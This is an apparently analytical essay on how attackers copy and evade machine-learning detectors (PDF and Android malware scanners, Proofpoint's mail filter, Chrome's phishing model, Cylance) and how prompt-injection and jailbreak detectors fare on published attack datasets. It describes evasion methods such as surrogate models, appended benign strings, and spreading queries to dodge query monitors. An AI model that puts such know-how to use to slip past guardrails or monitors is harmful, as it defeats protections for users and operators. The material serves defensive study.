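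The loss is sometimes smaller. *NetGuise* (2026), a study of disguising network traffic from censors, reports a gap of 5.8% to 14.4% between attacks on the surrogate and attacks on independently trained models with the same architecture.

The attacker in the digit experiment also has a harder task than evading a detector. Making an eight look like a three counts as a failure if the attacker wanted a five. A detector can give only one wrong answer for a harmful input, so any error is the one the attacker wants. Suciu and colleagues also note that earlier researchers had achieved more than 80% with limited knowledge. They attribute this to how those researchers expanded the attacker's training set, which produced a closer copy of the target.

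The attack succeeded even less often when the attacker didn't know all the features. When Suciu and colleagues cropped the border off the images the attacker could see, hiding 32% or 62% of the pixels, fewer than 10% of attempts succeeded. On a malware detector, they instead tested poisoning, in which the attacker slips misleading examples into the training set. About half of these attacks worked when the attacker had full knowledge, but at most 12% worked when the attacker knew only some of the features. Neither test used a PDF scanner, but both support Šrndić and Laskov's view that hiding the features is more important than hiding the training data.

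Makers of security products seem to agree. Suciu and colleagues report that commercial malware detectors often combine known features with undisclosed ones, such as a program's reputation among other users. Even an attacker who finds out about a feature like reputation may be unable to change it.

### Newer attacks on malware detectors

More recent malware studies have usually changed several things at once. According to *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), researchers usually give the surrogate the same features as the target but a smaller training set, a different architecture or both. A successful attack of this kind shows that the attacker didn't need the original data, but not how much better the attacker would have done with it.

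*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent example, with 379,680 trials against seven kinds of Android malware detector. The attacker trains a surrogate on different data from the target's and sees only the target's labels. The attacker then uses the surrogate to train a program that learns which changes to make and when to test the result on the target, rather than to prepare finished files. The changes add pieces of code from harmless apps and leave the malware's own behaviour intact.

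This attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average. McFadden and colleagues also compared two ways of using a surrogate, across 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target. Attackers could either send the target the files that had fooled the surrogate, or apply the method learned on the surrogate afresh to the target. Reusing the method gave a success rate 82% higher, in relative terms, than reusing the files. An attacker can therefore learn a useful method from an inaccurate surrogate, then use the target's answers to correct the details.

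These results weaken the case for secrecy more than the PDFrate study does. The attackers in that study submitted only finished files and could not learn from failures. The original training data mainly helped them predict accurately whether a file would evade detection. An attacker who can query the target needs that prediction less, although it still saves queries.

### Training on an expected attack

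A maker can also try to prepare a detector for future attacks by adding examples of them to its training data. PDFrate's designers proposed this, and Šrndić and Laskov, who call it "vaccination", tested it. The designers imagined an attacker who knows the average and spread of the most important features among harmless files. This attacker replaces those features in a malicious file with random values typical of harmless files. To vaccinate the detector, the maker alters some of the malicious training files in the same way and keeps their "malicious" labels.

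Šrndić and Laskov tested vaccination on their own copy of PDFrate. When they vaccinated the copy against the random-value attack, it detected that attack well, but its accuracy against mimicry fell below 10%. When they vaccinated it against mimicry instead, it detected mimicry again. They concluded that vaccination works if the maker anticipates the right attack, but they thought this unrealistic in practice.

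PDFrate's designers showed that vaccination could stop one attack, but that attack turned out to be almost useless to a real attacker. They had simulated it by changing the numbers that describe a file, not the file itself. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to create PDFs with the required numbers, they could alter only five of the ten most important features, and altering one often changed others by accident. The resulting files did little to fool the detector.

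Vaccination gives a maker another reason to hide the training data, because an attacker who knows which attacks the maker included can choose a different one. Unlike the earlier reasons, this one applies mainly to the harmful examples.

Training a detector on a strong attack may also give some protection against weaker ones. McFadden and colleagues trained Android detectors on examples from their own attack, which reduced the success rates of both that attack and an older one to below 17%, even though the attackers had full access to the detectors. Training on the older attack instead left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. But both attacks were limited to the same set of possible changes to an app, and the protection weakened as the attackers gained kinds of changes that the detector's maker had not used in training.

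## What deployed detectors have given away, and what can be done about it

Researchers have copied or evaded several commercial detectors without, as far as the published accounts show, seeing any of the training data. One product revealed its scores, and two others put the model on customers' computers. A detector that reveals only labels still answers queries, and its maker may give every customer the same model. Hiding the training data stops none of these leaks, though it can help a maker recognise suspicious queries.

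### Scores in mail headers

Proofpoint's mail filter, Email Protection, wrote its scores into each message's headers, lines of technical information that recipients can normally display. In March 2020, MITRE, which runs the public catalogue of software flaws, published a record of this as CVE-2019-20634. According to the record, an attacker could collect the scores, train a "copy-cat" model on them, and use the copy to write emails that the real filter would score favourably. The flaw affected versions up to 8 September 2019.

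The record rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low". An attacker could exploit it over the network without an account or any help from the victim, but the attack was complex, and the only harm the rating counts is a small loss of confidential information. It leaves out any malicious email that later gets through. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 4.3, or "medium", on an older version of the same scale. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the US government's entry, files the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", which is a poor fit because the filter was apparently working as designed.

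Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says that the affected engine is MLX and that customers commonly use it with another scoring service. If so, a copy of MLX alone would not predict whether a message would reach the inbox, but it would still help an attacker lower one of the scores. The case is good evidence that private training data did not prevent copying, but the official record doesn't give the copy's accuracy or the amount of mail that got past the filter, so the case is weak evidence of how much harm a copy can do.

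The obvious remedy is to remove the scores before a message reaches its recipient. A score that is a whole number from 0 to 100 can carry up to log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits of information, while a label can carry at most one. If the filter blocks only 1% of the messages an attacker observes, the attacker can usually guess the label in advance, so each label carries only about 0.08 bits on average. Removing scores therefore most hinders an attacker who only collects ordinary mail. An attacker who writes messages close to the filter's boundary, where the label is hard to predict, learns more from each label.

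Labels can still be enough to train a copy, as Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*. The maker chose a family of rules, such as all weighted sums of certain words, and an algorithm that can find a nearly optimal rule in that family from a reasonable number of examples. The attacker can run the same algorithm on the detector's own labels. Some rule in the family is certain to match those labels perfectly, because the detector is itself one of those rules. The maker had no such guarantee, because the family might not contain a rule that perfectly matches people's judgements of what is spam.

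A standard result in learning theory suggests how much easier this can make the attacker's task. Suppose the family contains 2¹⁰⁰ rules, and the learner wants to be 95% sure of coming within one percentage point of the best possible error rate. If a perfect rule exists,

(1/0.01) × (ln 2¹⁰⁰ + ln 20) ≈ 7,200

examples are enough. If there may be no perfect rule, the corresponding guarantee requires

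(2/0.01²) × (ln 2¹⁰⁰ + ln 40) ≈ 1.5 million.

Both figures are worst-case guarantees, so a real learner might need far fewer examples. But an attacker may need less data than the detector's maker did.

Vorobeychik and Li tested their theorem on a public collection of Enron company email. They trained spam filters on it, then trained copies using only the filters' labels. The results broadly agreed with the theorem, more closely for a support vector machine than for naive Bayes. The researchers attribute the difference largely to the support vector machine being the more effective algorithm, which helped the attacker as much as the defender.

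The theorem assumes that the attacker's messages come from the same source as the filter's mail, and private training data can make such messages hard to get. It guarantees only that the copy will usually agree with the filter on ordinary messages, not on disguised spam. Many neural networks fall outside the theorem because nobody has proved that their training algorithms always find a nearly optimal rule efficiently.

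A maker that has to return scores can add misleading noise to them. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, object that this may make the service less useful to honest customers and doesn't apply to a service that returns only labels. Zhao and colleagues also think that protecting a model without making it perform worse is particularly hard in high-stakes applications, which need both security and accuracy.

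### Models on users' computers

An attacker doesn't need to infer a model from its answers if the maker has already supplied a copy. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) studied the filter that Google's Chrome browser used to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Chrome had more than a billion users at the time. Google trained the filter offline on a large collection of pages and sent the finished model to each browser.

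The filter used logistic regression, like the toy mail filter with its scores converted to confidences, but one rule could combine up to four features. The total before conversion was

*T* = *W*₁ + Σ *Wᵢ* × (product of the feature values in rule *i*).

The detector had 2,130 rules and 1,009 distinct features, such as phrases on the page or parts of its web address. If the converted score was at least 0.5, Chrome checked the address with Google's servers and blocked the page if they confirmed the suspicion. It displayed lower-scoring pages without this check.

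Google had tried to hide the features by storing only their hashes, which are codes that are easy to calculate from text but practically impossible to convert back. Hashing works well for a long random password, but the filter's features had to be phrases and addresses that occur on real web pages. Liang and colleagues could therefore guess them by hashing entries from public collections of text and addresses and looking for matches.

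They recovered 815 of the 1,009 features. This gave them 1,807 complete rules, or 84.8% of the total, and parts of another 196. Public text in seven languages was enough to recover 292 of the 432 phrases in under nine hours. Like training data used as a key, the features were useful because they resembled the filter's inputs, and that resemblance made them possible to guess.

Liang and colleagues then altered 100 recent phishing pages. The researchers were still missing 15% of the rules, but all 100 pages got past the filter, both when they added features that lowered the score and when they removed features that raised it. With the kind of addition that required the fewest features, a page needed an average of 2.2 new features and at most six. One page that imitated a bank's login screen went from a score of 0.9986 to 0.2784 after six additions, a fall in *T* from about +6.6 to −1.0.

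Liang and colleagues suggested that Google could use longer phrases, which would be harder to guess at random, but an attacker could still take phrases from real pages. Google could also withhold the program's source code or deliberately make the code confusing. That would make the attack harder but not prevent it, because an attacker who controls the computer can watch the program run. They concluded that protecting a detector on a user's computer was still an open problem.

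Google later added a more complex model, a neural network that examines images of pages. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports that attackers could completely bypass this classifier too, with pages that kept their usual appearance.

In a similar case in 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security firm Skylight Cyber evaded Cylance's antivirus product, CylancePROTECT, which used a neural network to decide whether programs were malicious. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that they studied the product's engine and model. Their own account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes a strong bias in favour of one computer game. By appending certain text to malicious files, they could make the product classify most of those files as harmless, without rewriting the malware.

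CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85% for this method, while Cylance's own tests found 50%. The note says that even an unsophisticated attacker could use the method and, at either rate, would need little effort to find a version that worked.

Cylance issued a patch within three days of publication. It added controls to detect tampering with features, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company said the flaw was fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability-reporting centre at Carnegie Mellon University, expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features.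 It inferred this from attacks on other neural networks, such as those used in face recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would limit such attacks.

A maker can avoid exposing the model by keeping it on a server and having customers submit their files or pages. This is slower and less private, and the detector doesn't work offline. Chrome avoided some of these drawbacks by combining a local filter with a server check, but the server examined only the pages that the local filter selected. An attacker who fooled the local model, which was weaker and more exposed, therefore avoided the server check too.

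The CERT Coordination Center recommends combining learned detectors with signatures, hand-written rules and checks at other points, such as the mail server. A file padded with harmless-looking text to fool a neural network may still contain a known malicious pattern.

### Customers who send suspicious queries

A maker that keeps its model on a server can look for customers who seem to be copying it. FDINet, the monitor that Yao and colleagues designed for image classifiers, uses the private training data as a reference for what ordinary queries look like. For each class, it selects training images that the model classifies with high confidence. On CIFAR-10, it uses 100 per class.

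A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer converts it into a new set of numbers. If the model classifies a customer's image as a ship, FDINet compares these numbers with those for the 100 reference ships. Writing *F*ₗ for the output of layer *l*, the distance from reference image *j* is

*d*(*l*, *j*) = ‖*F*ₗ(query) − *F*ₗ(reference *j*)‖.

Five layers and 100 reference images give 500 distances. A second, small classifier uses them to judge whether the query resembles the training data. Since one unusual image proves little, FDINet averages these judgements over a batch of queries. For batches of 50 on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.47, so FDINet raised an alarm if at least 24 of the 50 images looked abnormal.

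The table gives the share of attackers' batches that FDINet flagged on CIFAR-10. Each row covers two attacks. In the last column, the attackers knew about the monitor and altered their images to resemble the reference images.

| Images sent by the attacker | Batches of 50 | Batches of 500 | With disguised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated images | 98–100% | 100% | 99–100% |
| A few training images, altered many times | 90–93% | 91–93% | 90–93% |
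| Real photographs | 80–82% | 90–92% | 32–64% |

The photographs were the hardest to flag because they came from a collection that partly overlaps with CIFAR-10. Realistic inputs therefore make a copier harder to detect, and they also produce better copies. FDINet almost always caught the attackers who had no real images, but those attackers already needed millions of queries.

Yao and colleagues say the disguise slightly reduced detection of attackers with photographs, which seems too favourable a description of the CIFAR-10 result. But the effect varied between tasks, and on pictures of traffic signs, FDINet still flagged more than 99% of the disguised photographs.

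To create the disguise, the attacker needed a small batch of the private training images to imitate. The detector's maker therefore has a reason to keep its training data secret, even if someone could copy the detector without it. Yao and colleagues didn't test a disguise based on substitute images, so it isn't clear how much the secrecy helps.

A copier can also hide suspicious queries among ordinary ones. In the experiments, avoiding an alarm this way required 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total. That increase would matter more to someone who already needed 20 million queries than to someone using a public image generator, whose bill would rise from $22.50 to between $56 and $131.

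Monitors can also flag honest customers. With batches of 50 queries, FDINet's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was as high as 4.1%. If that rate applied independently to each batch, an honest customer would have an even chance of being flagged within about 17 batches, or 850 queries. FDINet raised no false alarms in tests with batches of 500, but with larger batches an attacker gets more answers before the alarm. An older monitor, PRADA, did much worse. With batches of 500, it flagged 28% to 39% of batches from attackers with photographs and 36% of batches from honest customers.

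Attackers who split their queries among several accounts are harder to catch. FDINet treats two suspicious accounts as partners if a statistical test finds no significant difference between their queries. Yao and colleagues tested it on a simulated service with 100 customers, 2 to 20 of them working together, and report more than 91% accuracy in identifying collaborators. That figure is hard to interpret. At most 190 of the 4,950 possible pairs of customers were collaborating, so if the figure covers all pairs, a monitor that never flagged any would be at least 96% accurate.

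It is also unclear how well this kind of monitor would protect a spam filter, a malware scanner or the commercial language-model guardrails copied in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*. Yao and colleagues tested FDINet only on image classifiers, though they expected the method to work for language models. Spam is normal traffic for a spam filter, so its monitor can't treat harmful messages as abnormal, and a spammer's test messages may look much like everyone else's spam. The monitor also needs enough queries to identify an attack, and the spammer in the earlier example got past the mail filter with three.

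### One model for every customer

An evasion found on one copy of a detector works on every identical copy. In *Defeating Machine Learning* (2015), Klein and Peters, data scientists at a security vendor, proposed giving each customer a model trained on somewhat different data.

They suggested three ways to vary the data. The maker could train each model on a different random selection from its own collection, but this would add no new information. Each customer's model could train on files it had already classified, but this would mostly reinforce what it had already learned. Klein and Peters preferred a third method, in which each customer's analysts correct the detector's mistakes and add the relabeled files to its training set. The customer doesn't have to share these files with anyone, and an attacker who buys the product gets a model trained without them.

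To test this, Klein and Peters started with a malware detector trained on 20,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious files. They then trained ten variants, adding to each training set 1,000 harmless files that the original had misclassified. On other files, the variants were about as accurate as the original, averaging 2.3% false positives and 3.2% false negatives. But any two variants shared only about 46% of their errors.

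If a malicious file that evades one variant has a 46% chance of evading another, an attacker who prepares it on one customer's detector will fail against more than half of the others. This protects customers much better than identical models would, with no clear loss of accuracy. The protection may also be easier to renew than most secrets about a detector, since a customer can choose new local files and retrain.

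The 46% refers to ordinary errors, though, and an attacker could buy several variants and search for a file that fools all of them, much as Nasr and colleagues did with several versions of Magika. Klein and Peters also took malware that beat the original model and showed it being tested against four of the variants, but their slides give no success rates and don't compare the variants with models retrained on identical data. Some of the variation may therefore have come from chance in training rather than from the local files.

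A maker can also keep two different models on its server and choose between them at random for each input. Vorobeychik and Li worked out when this is worthwhile. Suppose the models disagree on a share Δ of ordinary inputs, and the server uses the first with probability *p*. With unlimited examples, the attacker's best copy will still disagree with the server's answers on a share of inputs equal to

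Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

The maximum is Δ/2, when the server uses each model half the time. But two accurate models can't disagree very often. If their error rates are 2% and 3%, Δ is at most 5%, so the copy will be wrong about the server's answers at most 2.5% of the time. In Vorobeychik and Li's experiments with the Enron mail, switching between two filters trained on different features made copying less accurate, but the benefit faded as the filters gained more training data and became more alike.

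Vorobeychik and Li find that whether a server should choose randomly between two models depends on the type of attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker prepares one input to fool one of the models. The server should then always use each model half the time, because otherwise the attacker would prepare the input for the model used more often. In an indiscriminate attack, which affects a broad range of inputs, the server should usually use the more accurate model, since randomising adds little protection and causes more ordinary mistakes. Vorobeychik and Li suggest that spam is closer to an indiscriminate attack and that spear phishing, which is aimed at particular people, is closer to a targeted one.

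Even against targeted attacks, their model predicts little benefit. It assumes that an input prepared for one model will also fool the other with probability 1 − Δ. The attack then succeeds with probability

½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ/2,

or 97.5% if Δ is 5%. This has the odd consequence that two more accurate models give worse protection, because they disagree less often.

I think this underestimates the value of randomising. Δ measures how often the models disagree on all inputs, including the many easy ones that both classify correctly. An evader's input has already fooled one model, so what matters is how often such inputs also fool the other. If 46% did, as with the ordinary errors of Klein and Peters's variants, the attack would succeed with probability ½ + ½ × 0.46 = 73%. Deliberately designed attacks could fool both models more often. Either way, the advice would still be to use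 each model half the time.

Randomising has another weakness if the attacker can resend a message. A message that fools only one of the two models has a 50% chance of getting through on the first attempt, but about a 97% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. Giving each customer a fixed variant avoids this problem, because resending the same message gets the same answer.

### Retraining and the life of a copy

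When a maker retrains a detector, existing copies match it less closely. Liang and colleagues note that Chrome regularly downloaded updated versions of its phishing model. Cylance said that learned models need periodic retraining.

Neither account measures how quickly a copy becomes outdated. To find out, researchers would have to keep a copy unchanged and test it against each new version of the target. They would also need to record how many existing evasions still worked, since a copy could lose fidelity on ordinary inputs but still help an evader.

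The evidence suggests that evasive files stop working sooner than the methods used to make them. Files prepared for one version of Magika often failed on a retrained one, whereas the method that McFadden and colleagues' attack had learned carried over better than the files it had produced. Similarly, the CERT Coordination Center said that Cylance's patch should stop the particular strings researchers had found, but that their method of finding manipulable features would probably work on other learned detectors too.

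Retraining also depends on the maker noticing the attack. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* argues that some defences make this harder. A very strict detector, which passes only inputs closely resembling known harmless ones, is hard to evade, but any attack that succeeds must look almost exactly like harmless data. The maker will then struggle to find these inputs or to train a new model that separates them from legitimate ones. Attacks that evade a less strict detector may look more distinctive, so the maker can correct the model more easily. The paper makes the same criticism of complex and randomised detectors, which delay attackers but reveal information that makes later attacks harder to recognise.

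A maker therefore has to consider how quickly it can fix a detector as well as how long the detector resists attack. Suppose one detector resists attackers for 100 days but its maker needs 50 days to notice and fix an evasion, while another resists for 40 days and its maker needs only five. If the cycle repeats, the first is compromised a third of the time and the second a ninth. These figures are invented, but they show why the detector that takes longest to break may not give the best protection.

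Recent work gives makers no standard solution. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues described defences against copying as fragmented, each with its own advantages and limitations, and said this made it hard for practitioners to choose. The most encouraging result from a deployed system is Google's strengthened version of Magika, which is harder to fool whether or not attackers have a copy.

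## What happens when a detector is trained on published attacks

Anyone building a detector for attacks on language models can download most of the harmful half of its training set. The attacks are mainly prompt injections, which plant instructions in text that a model will read, and jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model gives an answer it would normally refuse. Only some detectors are meant to catch plain harmful requests, which ask for the same answer without any trick, so detectors' test results are easy to misread.

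### Where published attacks come from

Many published attacks come from games and competitions. In the online game Tensor Trust, players write instructions that make a language model guard a pretend bank account, then try to get past other players' instructions. The first release of the game's data had over 126,000 attacks. In a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine-learning security, teams gave models a secret to keep and tried to extract one another's secrets, which produced over 137,000 conversations. In LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge, contestants submitted over 460,000 attacks, emailing a simulated assistant to try to make it take actions its user hadn't asked for. Lakera, a company that sells a detector, has also published attacks. Its Mosscap collection contains 224,000 attempts to get a password out of a model, according to Fomin (2026) in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

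These collections are less varied than their size suggests, because every Mosscap player wanted a password and every LLMail-Inject contestant was attacking an email assistant. Researchers have also built smaller collections with other aims, such as AdvBench, which has 520 plain harmful requests, and BIPIA, which has unwanted instructions placed in emails, tables and computer code. A detector's maker usually combines several attack collections with harmless text, such as general questions or emails from the energy company Enron.

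### Rehearsing on the maker's own data

An attacker can download the same published attacks that the detector was trained on, train a similar detector, and practise on it offline. The attacker may then need fewer queries to the real detector, because similar training data make it easier to copy. The researchers who copied the safety filters of three commercial chat systems started this way.

Someone who reads the collections may also notice that they contain few attacks in some language or file format, where the detector may be weaker as a result. Fomin considers a similar risk, that attackers could exploit published results showing where detectors generalise badly. Fomin judges this risk small because attackers already get past detectors in practice and because a blind spot is harder to exploit than to discover.

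Fomin does not measure this. A direct test would give two groups of attackers the same number of queries to a detector and tell only one group which datasets its maker had used. The PDFrate experiment came close to this for malware, and having the original training files mainly helped attackers predict which disguised files would get past the detector. But those attackers had a complete training set, whereas someone who spots a gap in a collection knows only which attacks to try first.

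### Learning the collection instead of the attack

Training on published attacks can also make a detector worse. If a maker takes all its attacks from Mosscap and all its harmless text from the Enron emails, the detector could classify every training example correctly by learning to recognise office email, without learning anything about attacks.

Fomin, who works at the AI agent security vendor Zenity, tested how much this matters. The benchmark combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless text. Each detector ran a prompt through a language model, then used logistic regression to classify the prompt from the numbers computed inside the model.

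Fomin tested detectors in two ways and compared the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. In ordinary cross-validation, he split the prompts at random into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set, so every dataset appeared in both training and testing. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, he trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out.

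With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the detector's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. This means the share of attack-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165. The next table gives the Llama detector's accuracy on six datasets that came with their own test prompts.

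| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (attacks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless email) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (attacks and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

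All the Enron prompts are harmless, so every error on them is a false alarm. The detector flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when it had trained on others like them and 17.4% when it hadn't. If a company installed such a detector without adding its own email to the training data, the detector might block about one in six harmless messages.

The fall on Mosscap has more than one possible cause. In Fomin's benchmark, every Mosscap prompt came with the same instruction to keep a password secret, so a detector could have learned to recognise that instruction. But Mosscap was also the benchmark's main source of password attacks, so leaving it out of training removed many examples of that type of attack as well as the shared instruction.

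Fomin's next test, which left out whole categories instead of one dataset at a time, helps to separate the two explanations. The benchmark had three collections of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model processes for its user. Average accuracy on a left-out collection was 62.3% when the detector trained on the other two and 61.6% when all three were left out, so training on two collections had hardly helped it to recognise the third. Accuracy on plain harmful requests, however, fell from 71.1% with one of the two collections left out to 44.6% with both left out, so the detector had learned something from each that applied to the other.

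To look for quirks directly, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depended on a particular dataset. A feature's retention is the smallest value, over all the datasets, of

weight with the dataset left out / weight with every dataset included.

A retention near 1 means the feature is about as useful whichever dataset is left out. One feature that seemed to distinguish attacks well had a retention of only 0.03, because it lost nearly all its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. A cut-off of 0.3 would give half as many, and a cut-off of 0.7 would give twice as many.

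These 14 features look like shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.001 because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods of making a model less dependent on particular datasets also failed to close it, and the best raised accuracy on left-out data by 0.7 percentage points. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and Fomin found that the information it used partly overlapped with the information that identifies attacks. If so, removing the dataset information would also remove some of the information needed to detect attacks.

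The choice of language model also made a large difference. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a collection of injections hidden in the output of software tools, out of the training data, the detector built on Llama caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while one built on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B with the same training data caught none. Someone who knew the datasets but not the underlying model could not have predicted whether the detector would catch these attacks. This gives some support to Fomin's view that knowing about a gap is of limited use to an attacker.

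A maker who ran only cross-validation would see an AUC of 0.996 and wrongly expect a nearly perfect detector. The attacker with the substitute PDF files similarly had no warning that the surrogate was poor.

### Choosing a detector by its score at home

A detector that does best on its training collections may not do best on others. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several kinds of detector on 694 prompts from three public collections and tested them on prompts from the same collections and from elsewhere. They measured performance mainly by F1, which for attacks is

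2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed).

The researchers calculated "macro-F1" by averaging the detector's F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Test prompts | Best detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unused prompts from the training collections | A neural network, RoBERTa | 0.95 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | Another neural network, DeBERTa | 0.75 |
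| Injections, and harmless prompts containing suspicious words | Word counts | 0.81 |
| Qualifire's collection of injections | A model of the text's meaning with hand-written rules | 0.73 |

The word-count detector had the lowest score on the training collections, 0.60, but the highest on the third test, 0.81. A developer who chose a detector by the training-collection scores would have rejected it. When Akinrele and Gowda added checks for typical attack phrases, its score rose to 0.64 on the training collections but fell to 0.62 on the third test, where harmless prompts used similar phrases.

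The differences were greater when false alarms had to be rare. When at most 5% of harmless prompts could be flagged, a version of RoBERTa with hand-written rules caught 96% of attacks from the training collections, but only 59% of the harmful requests in the second test and 31% of the attacks in Qualifire. LLM Guard, which Akinrele and Gowda did not train, was just as inconsistent. It uses an open model from the company ProtectAI, and it scored 0.45 on the third test but 0.72 on Qualifire, nearly equal to the best result there.

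A detector's scores may also show no uncertainty about unfamiliar attacks. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested ProtectAI's model and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a public collection, then applied it unchanged to five test sets. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. In every case, the detector gave the attacks it missed an average probability of between 0.99 and 1.00 of being harmless.

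This measure depends partly on the threshold. If the threshold were 0.01, every missed attack would have a value above 0.99 by definition. Biswas also reports an error over all attacks, whether missed or caught, which does not depend on the threshold. For documents containing scams or misinformation, Prompt Guard 2's estimates for the attacks averaged 0.91 below the correct value of 1.

The standard measure of calibration, which averages over harmless inputs too, gave an error of only 0.06 on the same documents. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so an error of 0.91 on each could add no more than

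(60/838) × 0.91 ≈ 0.065

to the average. A maker who relied on the standard measure could conclude that the detector's estimates were trustworthy, and attacks are usually much rarer in real use than in this test.

Biswas traced the misses to what the detectors had learned to look for. One experiment varied whether an instruction sounded harmful and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The detectors responded to harmful wording, but hiding an instruction in a document did not make them more likely to flag it. All three passed, with high confidence, injections that changed what a model did without using harmful words. One would expect this of detectors whose training attacks mostly contain harmful language, but Biswas did not vary the training data, so the experiment can't show that published datasets were responsible. The detectors missed most of the injections that worked when Biswas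 tried them on two language models.

### A fall from 1.000 to 0.000

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) seems to show an extreme case of a detector memorising public attacks. ProtectAI's model scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts written by a language model, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, part of the public benchmark JailbreakBench. The researchers describe this as evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to recognise attacks published after the model's release. All of them work at Quickium, which plans to build a proprietary detector for its customers.

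The second test set appears to contain plain harmful and harmless requests rather than jailbreaks. Neves and colleagues report the share of "harmful content" that each model caught, and Akinrele and Gowda describe JailbreakBench as a source of harmful and harmless prompts on similar themes. Fomin tested the same ProtectAI model and found that it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but 0% of plain harmful requests. Plain requests contain no tricks for a jailbreak detector to find, so the fall from 1.000 to 0.000 probably reflects a change of task and is not good evidence of memorisation.

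The score of 0.000 is odd for another reason. Neves and colleagues report the best F1 that each model achieved over a range of thresholds. If half of the 200 prompts are harmful, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of

(2 × 100) / (2 × 100 + 100 + 0) ≈ 0.667.

A search that included a low enough threshold should therefore have given any model a score of at least 0.667. The researchers' own detector, GuardNet, scored 0.714, only slightly better than flagging everything, and it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. It scored 0.92 on the 50 synthetic prompts, but the researchers had chosen its threshold on those same prompts, and they acknowledge that the prompts may overlap with known attacks.

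### Commercial and open detectors

Product tests face the same difficulty in deciding what counts as an attack. In *BELLS-O*, the broadest recent comparison, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised detectors and general language models instructed to act as detectors. They declare no competing interests.

The jailbreak data came from two public collections and two sets that the researchers made themselves. For one of their own sets, they took 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests and disguised each in several ways, such as by encoding it or placing it in a role-playing scenario, which produced 6,406 prompts. They counted disguised harmless requests as harmless. The prompt injection data came only from two public collections.

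| Test | Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard (commercial, specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 (commercial, general) | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (commercial, general) | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injections | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard (open, specialised) | 92.1% | 0.3% |

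Lakera Guard caught the most attacks in both tests, but it also raised many false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, 100 of them injections. At the rates in the table, Lakera Guard would catch 96 injections and flag about 14,400 harmless prompts. PIGuard would catch 92 injections and flag about 300 harmless ones.

On jailbreaks, the specialised detectors seem to have reacted to the disguise rather than to the request inside it. Whether that is a mistake depends on who is using the detector. A bank might be happy to block any encoded message, because its customers have no reason to send one, but Waibl and colleagues count blocking a harmless encoded message as a false alarm. They also asked the general models about harm rather than injection, which may explain why none of those models caught more than 69.2% of injections.

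Among the open detectors that Fomin tested, ProtectAI's caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's caught nearly all the indirect injections but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Meta's Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests and 27.4% of indirect injections. Fomin's own detector caught 66.7% of indirect injections when each collection was left out of training in turn, and it flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. It used the internal workings of a language model, while the others used only the text.

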